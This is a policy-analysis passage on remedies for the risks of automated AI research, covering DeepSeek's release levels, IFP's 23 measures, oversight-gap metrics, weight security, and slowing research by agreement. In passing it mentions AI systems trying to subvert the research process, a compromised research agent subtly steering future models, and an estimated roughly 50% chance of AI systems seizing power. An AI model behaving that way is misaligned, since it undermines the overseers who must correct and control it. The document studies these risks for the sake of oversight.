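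For this threat model, the policy's biggest gap is that automated AI research is not one of its four areas. DeepSeek might consider it under loss of control, but that area better fits the danger of a model improving itself than the danger of a person using it to build something else. A model that excels at AI research but is unremarkable in all four areas would apparently qualify for L1.

DeepSeek's levels also change as other models improve. If a rival publishes a stronger open model, DeepSeek can move its own model from L2 to L1 without making it safer. A model at L3 drops to L2 as the frontier advances. The policy may therefore only delay the release of a given ability. The red lines could set a fixed limit, but Actualno reports that DeepSeek bases them mainly on expert judgment. According to Inc. Russia, an internal ethics committee approves releases at L2, so outsiders have no say.

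Still, the policy is an improvement. DeepSeek tests a model without the filters that protect its online service, because people who download the weights won't have those filters. Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) adds that approval for the website doesn't count as approval to publish the weights, so DeepSeek could sell access to an L3 model without releasing the weights. But testing without filters doesn't show what someone could achieve by retraining the model, which is probably how an attacker would strengthen a harmful ability.

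### Which link each remedy would break

The main remedies act on different links of the chain, so a weakness in one need not defeat the others.

| Remedy | Link | What would get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting and automation metrics | Timing | Groups that report to nobody |
| Stronger weight security | Access, by theft | Distillation and open releases |
| Conditions on open release | Access, by download | Theft, and developers who reject the conditions |
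| Controls on chips and distillation | Construction | Small projects that alter existing models |
| Early access for defenders | Timing | Attacks on systems that take years to repair |
| Slowing research by agreement | Timing | Developers outside the agreement |

None of these laws, policies or standards directly controls the research labour that AI can supply. A company could try to refuse help with AI research, but it would also turn away students, start-ups and its best customers.

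Many of these measures appear in a plan by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. IFP wrote the plan after more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter in July 2026 asking the US government to help develop ways to "pace" automated AI development. IFP found good evidence that automation is advancing, but less evidence about how much it will speed up AI progress or how dangerous that would be. It therefore proposes 23 preparatory measures that should be worth having even if the danger proves small. It also rules out measures that would put cautious companies at a disadvantage or create a regulator that officials could easily abuse.

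Most of the 23 measures would build institutions, technology or infrastructure, and many need money or legislation from Congress, so they could hardly take effect within 4 to 7 months. The plan is better preparation for capabilities that are a few years away than for the companies' next releases.

### Reporting and automation metrics

Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose 14 metrics for the extent and effects of automation. Some are simple, such as the number of human researchers, the distribution of compute, and the share of research spending that goes to compute and other capital instead of staff. Others take more work. A company might compare people and AI systems in randomised trials, or re-examine old decisions to see how many errors its reviewers missed.

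The metrics are more informative together than separately. A fall in the number of researchers could result from a budget cut. But if a company also used AI for more high-stakes decisions and found more defects in AI-written code, it would have good reason to think that automation had outpaced oversight. Chan, Padarath and colleagues use the term "oversight gap" for the difference between the oversight a company needs and what it achieves.

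They recommend that governments set up confidential reporting, perhaps with industry-wide totals, and suggest starting with four metrics: high-stakes uses of AI, attempts by AI systems to subvert the research process, the distribution of compute, and capital's share of spending. Confidentiality should make companies more willing to share the figures, but it also leaves the public dependent on officials to notice problems and act on them.

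Reporting has a low direct cost compared with the other remedies, at least for figures that companies already collect. It would also give governments more time to act, because they could learn about a research-capable model during its months of internal use. If a model stays internal for three months and open models follow four months after its release, prompt reporting gives a government seven months instead of four.

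But reporting alone would not stop dangerous capabilities from spreading. All 14 metrics describe work inside AI companies, so governments would need separate tests to learn how much a model would help outsiders. Companies may also resist reporting, as Anthropic's removal of data from METR's study suggests.

IFP wants both voluntary publication and a federal law on transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. It also wants CAISI to receive at least $84 million a year to interpret the information. Stuart Harvey, the chief executive of a data company, argues in ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* that Britain should consider making transparency a condition of operating there. That would be stronger than relying on goodwill, though a company might leave Britain more readily than it would leave the United States or the EU.

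### Security, open releases and slower followers

Weight security has a tighter deadline than the other remedies, because a thief can steal a model without waiting for an open equivalent. A company that waits until its model crosses a threshold to begin work on SL3 may need another 6 to 12 months to finish, so it has to start before it has the model. Sarma and colleagues note that AI research agents already have an insider's access to a company's most sensitive code, data and models. Someone who compromised such an agent could steal from the company or subtly influence its future models. Companies would therefore have to restrict their agents as well as their staff, which would reduce the speed they gain from automation.

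IFP suggests that government agencies agree on security guidelines and try them out in a government facility. This would give companies a tested design, but they wouldn't have to follow it. A law could require a given level of security once a model's research ability crosses a threshold, so companies could no longer excuse weak security by saying that rivals do less. Critics could fairly object that inspectors don't yet have an agreed test of research ability, and that more secrecy can concentrate power.

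Conditions on open release are easier to apply, since a company only has to withhold its weights, but they mainly burden users. Inc. Russia notes that businesses run DeepSeek's models on their own machines to keep data private, and that closing the best models could make them more dependent on DeepSeek's online service. Both businesses and attackers could also switch to Alibaba or Moonshot AI.

One company's refusal to release a dangerous model has limited effect if another company releases a similar one. *Red Lines* (2026), a report on Chinese AI and US national security, counts at least seven Chinese developers with highly capable open models. If each had an independent 80 percent chance of withholding a dangerous model, the chance that all seven would do so would be about 21 percent. Each refusal could still delay the first release by weeks or months.

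Controls on chips and distillation slow the followers, which lengthens the interval in the formula above. Seven of IFP's 23 measures aim to extend the US lead, including tighter controls on chips and chip-making equipment, government help against distillation, and faster construction of power supplies and data centres. These controls do little to stop a group from altering an existing open model on a few hundred chips. They also mainly target China, whose cooperation any agreement to slow research would need. IFP sees the lead as a source of time and bargaining power, but it might also prompt Chinese officials to race.

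### Early access for defenders

Developers can give defenders a capable model before the public gets it. For cybersecurity this is probably the fastest remedy, because defenders can start finding and repairing flaws the day they get it. Anthropic did this with its Glasswing programme, and one of ChinaTalk's scenarios for Chinese policy is similar.

British Prime Minister Andy Burnham said November brought more AI-assisted cyberattacks than the previous six months combined. He also said there was evidence that AI had assisted an attack that forced the work and pensions ministry's services offline, though the investigation was unfinished. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the latest budget added £500 million for frontier AI testing, AI-powered defences, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils. A planned law would require essential services to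 report serious attacks within 24 hours.

Giving defenders early access to a model has two weaknesses as a protection against automated research. First, defenders can use a model that finds software flaws to learn what to fix, but nobody knows yet what an attacker would build with a research-capable model. Defenders would have to use it for research of their own, such as building better detection systems. Second, each trusted organisation with access is another place someone could steal it from. Biological defences take even longer, and IFP asks Congress and health agencies to invest in them now.

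### Slowing research by agreement

Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at CAISI who now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, favours acting soonest. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he argues that companies should probably slow down now, until they have the security and governance to stop when it matters most. He worries mainly about AI systems seizing power, and thinks there would be a roughly 50% chance of this if companies built AI as fast and as easily as they could. But time spent on better security for model weights would also help against thieves.

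IFP proposes acting only once a company crosses a threshold. Experts would set the threshold by specifying which kinds of automated research pose severe risks. If a company crossed it, incentives would shift its compute and staff towards safety research, defences or useful products. AI could still improve much faster than it does today. If the risk turns out to be small, this approach gives up less than an immediate slowdown would, but it relies on someone setting the threshold correctly and detecting in time when a company crosses it. IFP reports that leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect full automation by 2028, while a simple METR forecast puts 99 percent automation in 2032. A threshold may therefore have to be ready within two years.

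Hyperdimensional supports laws that keep people in practical control of AI development, but warns that alarm about self-improvement could lead governments to treat all use of AI in AI research as dangerous. Developers have long used AI to improve AI, and broad restrictions could slow economic growth and medical progress and weaken national security. IFP's threshold partly addresses this objection because most automated research would continue. The objection is more serious for proposals to slow everything now.

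A slowdown could also reduce the warning time if only the leaders took part. If the leading companies halved their pace while followers six months behind kept theirs, the gap would close within a year. The followers might then be the first to reach the next dangerous capability, and many of them publish their models' weights. Followers who depend on copying and distillation would slow down too, but nobody knows by how much. An agreement therefore has to include the main Chinese developers or be short enough to preserve most of the lead.

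IFP wants the US government to use its talks with China to develop joint guidelines for rapid capability growth and to prepare ways to verify compliance. Six of its measures concern verification, including test sites for monitoring hardware, prizes, and a data centre whose activities outsiders could fully verify. Burnham's proposed G20 agreement, the "Manchester Compact", would rest on the principles of human control, openness about risks, independent checks and public benefit. He admits that the world can't wait until the November 2027 summit to act. Britain could promote AISI's draft standards in the meantime, but a developer that wants to publish a dangerous model can decline to adopt them unless other governments make them binding.
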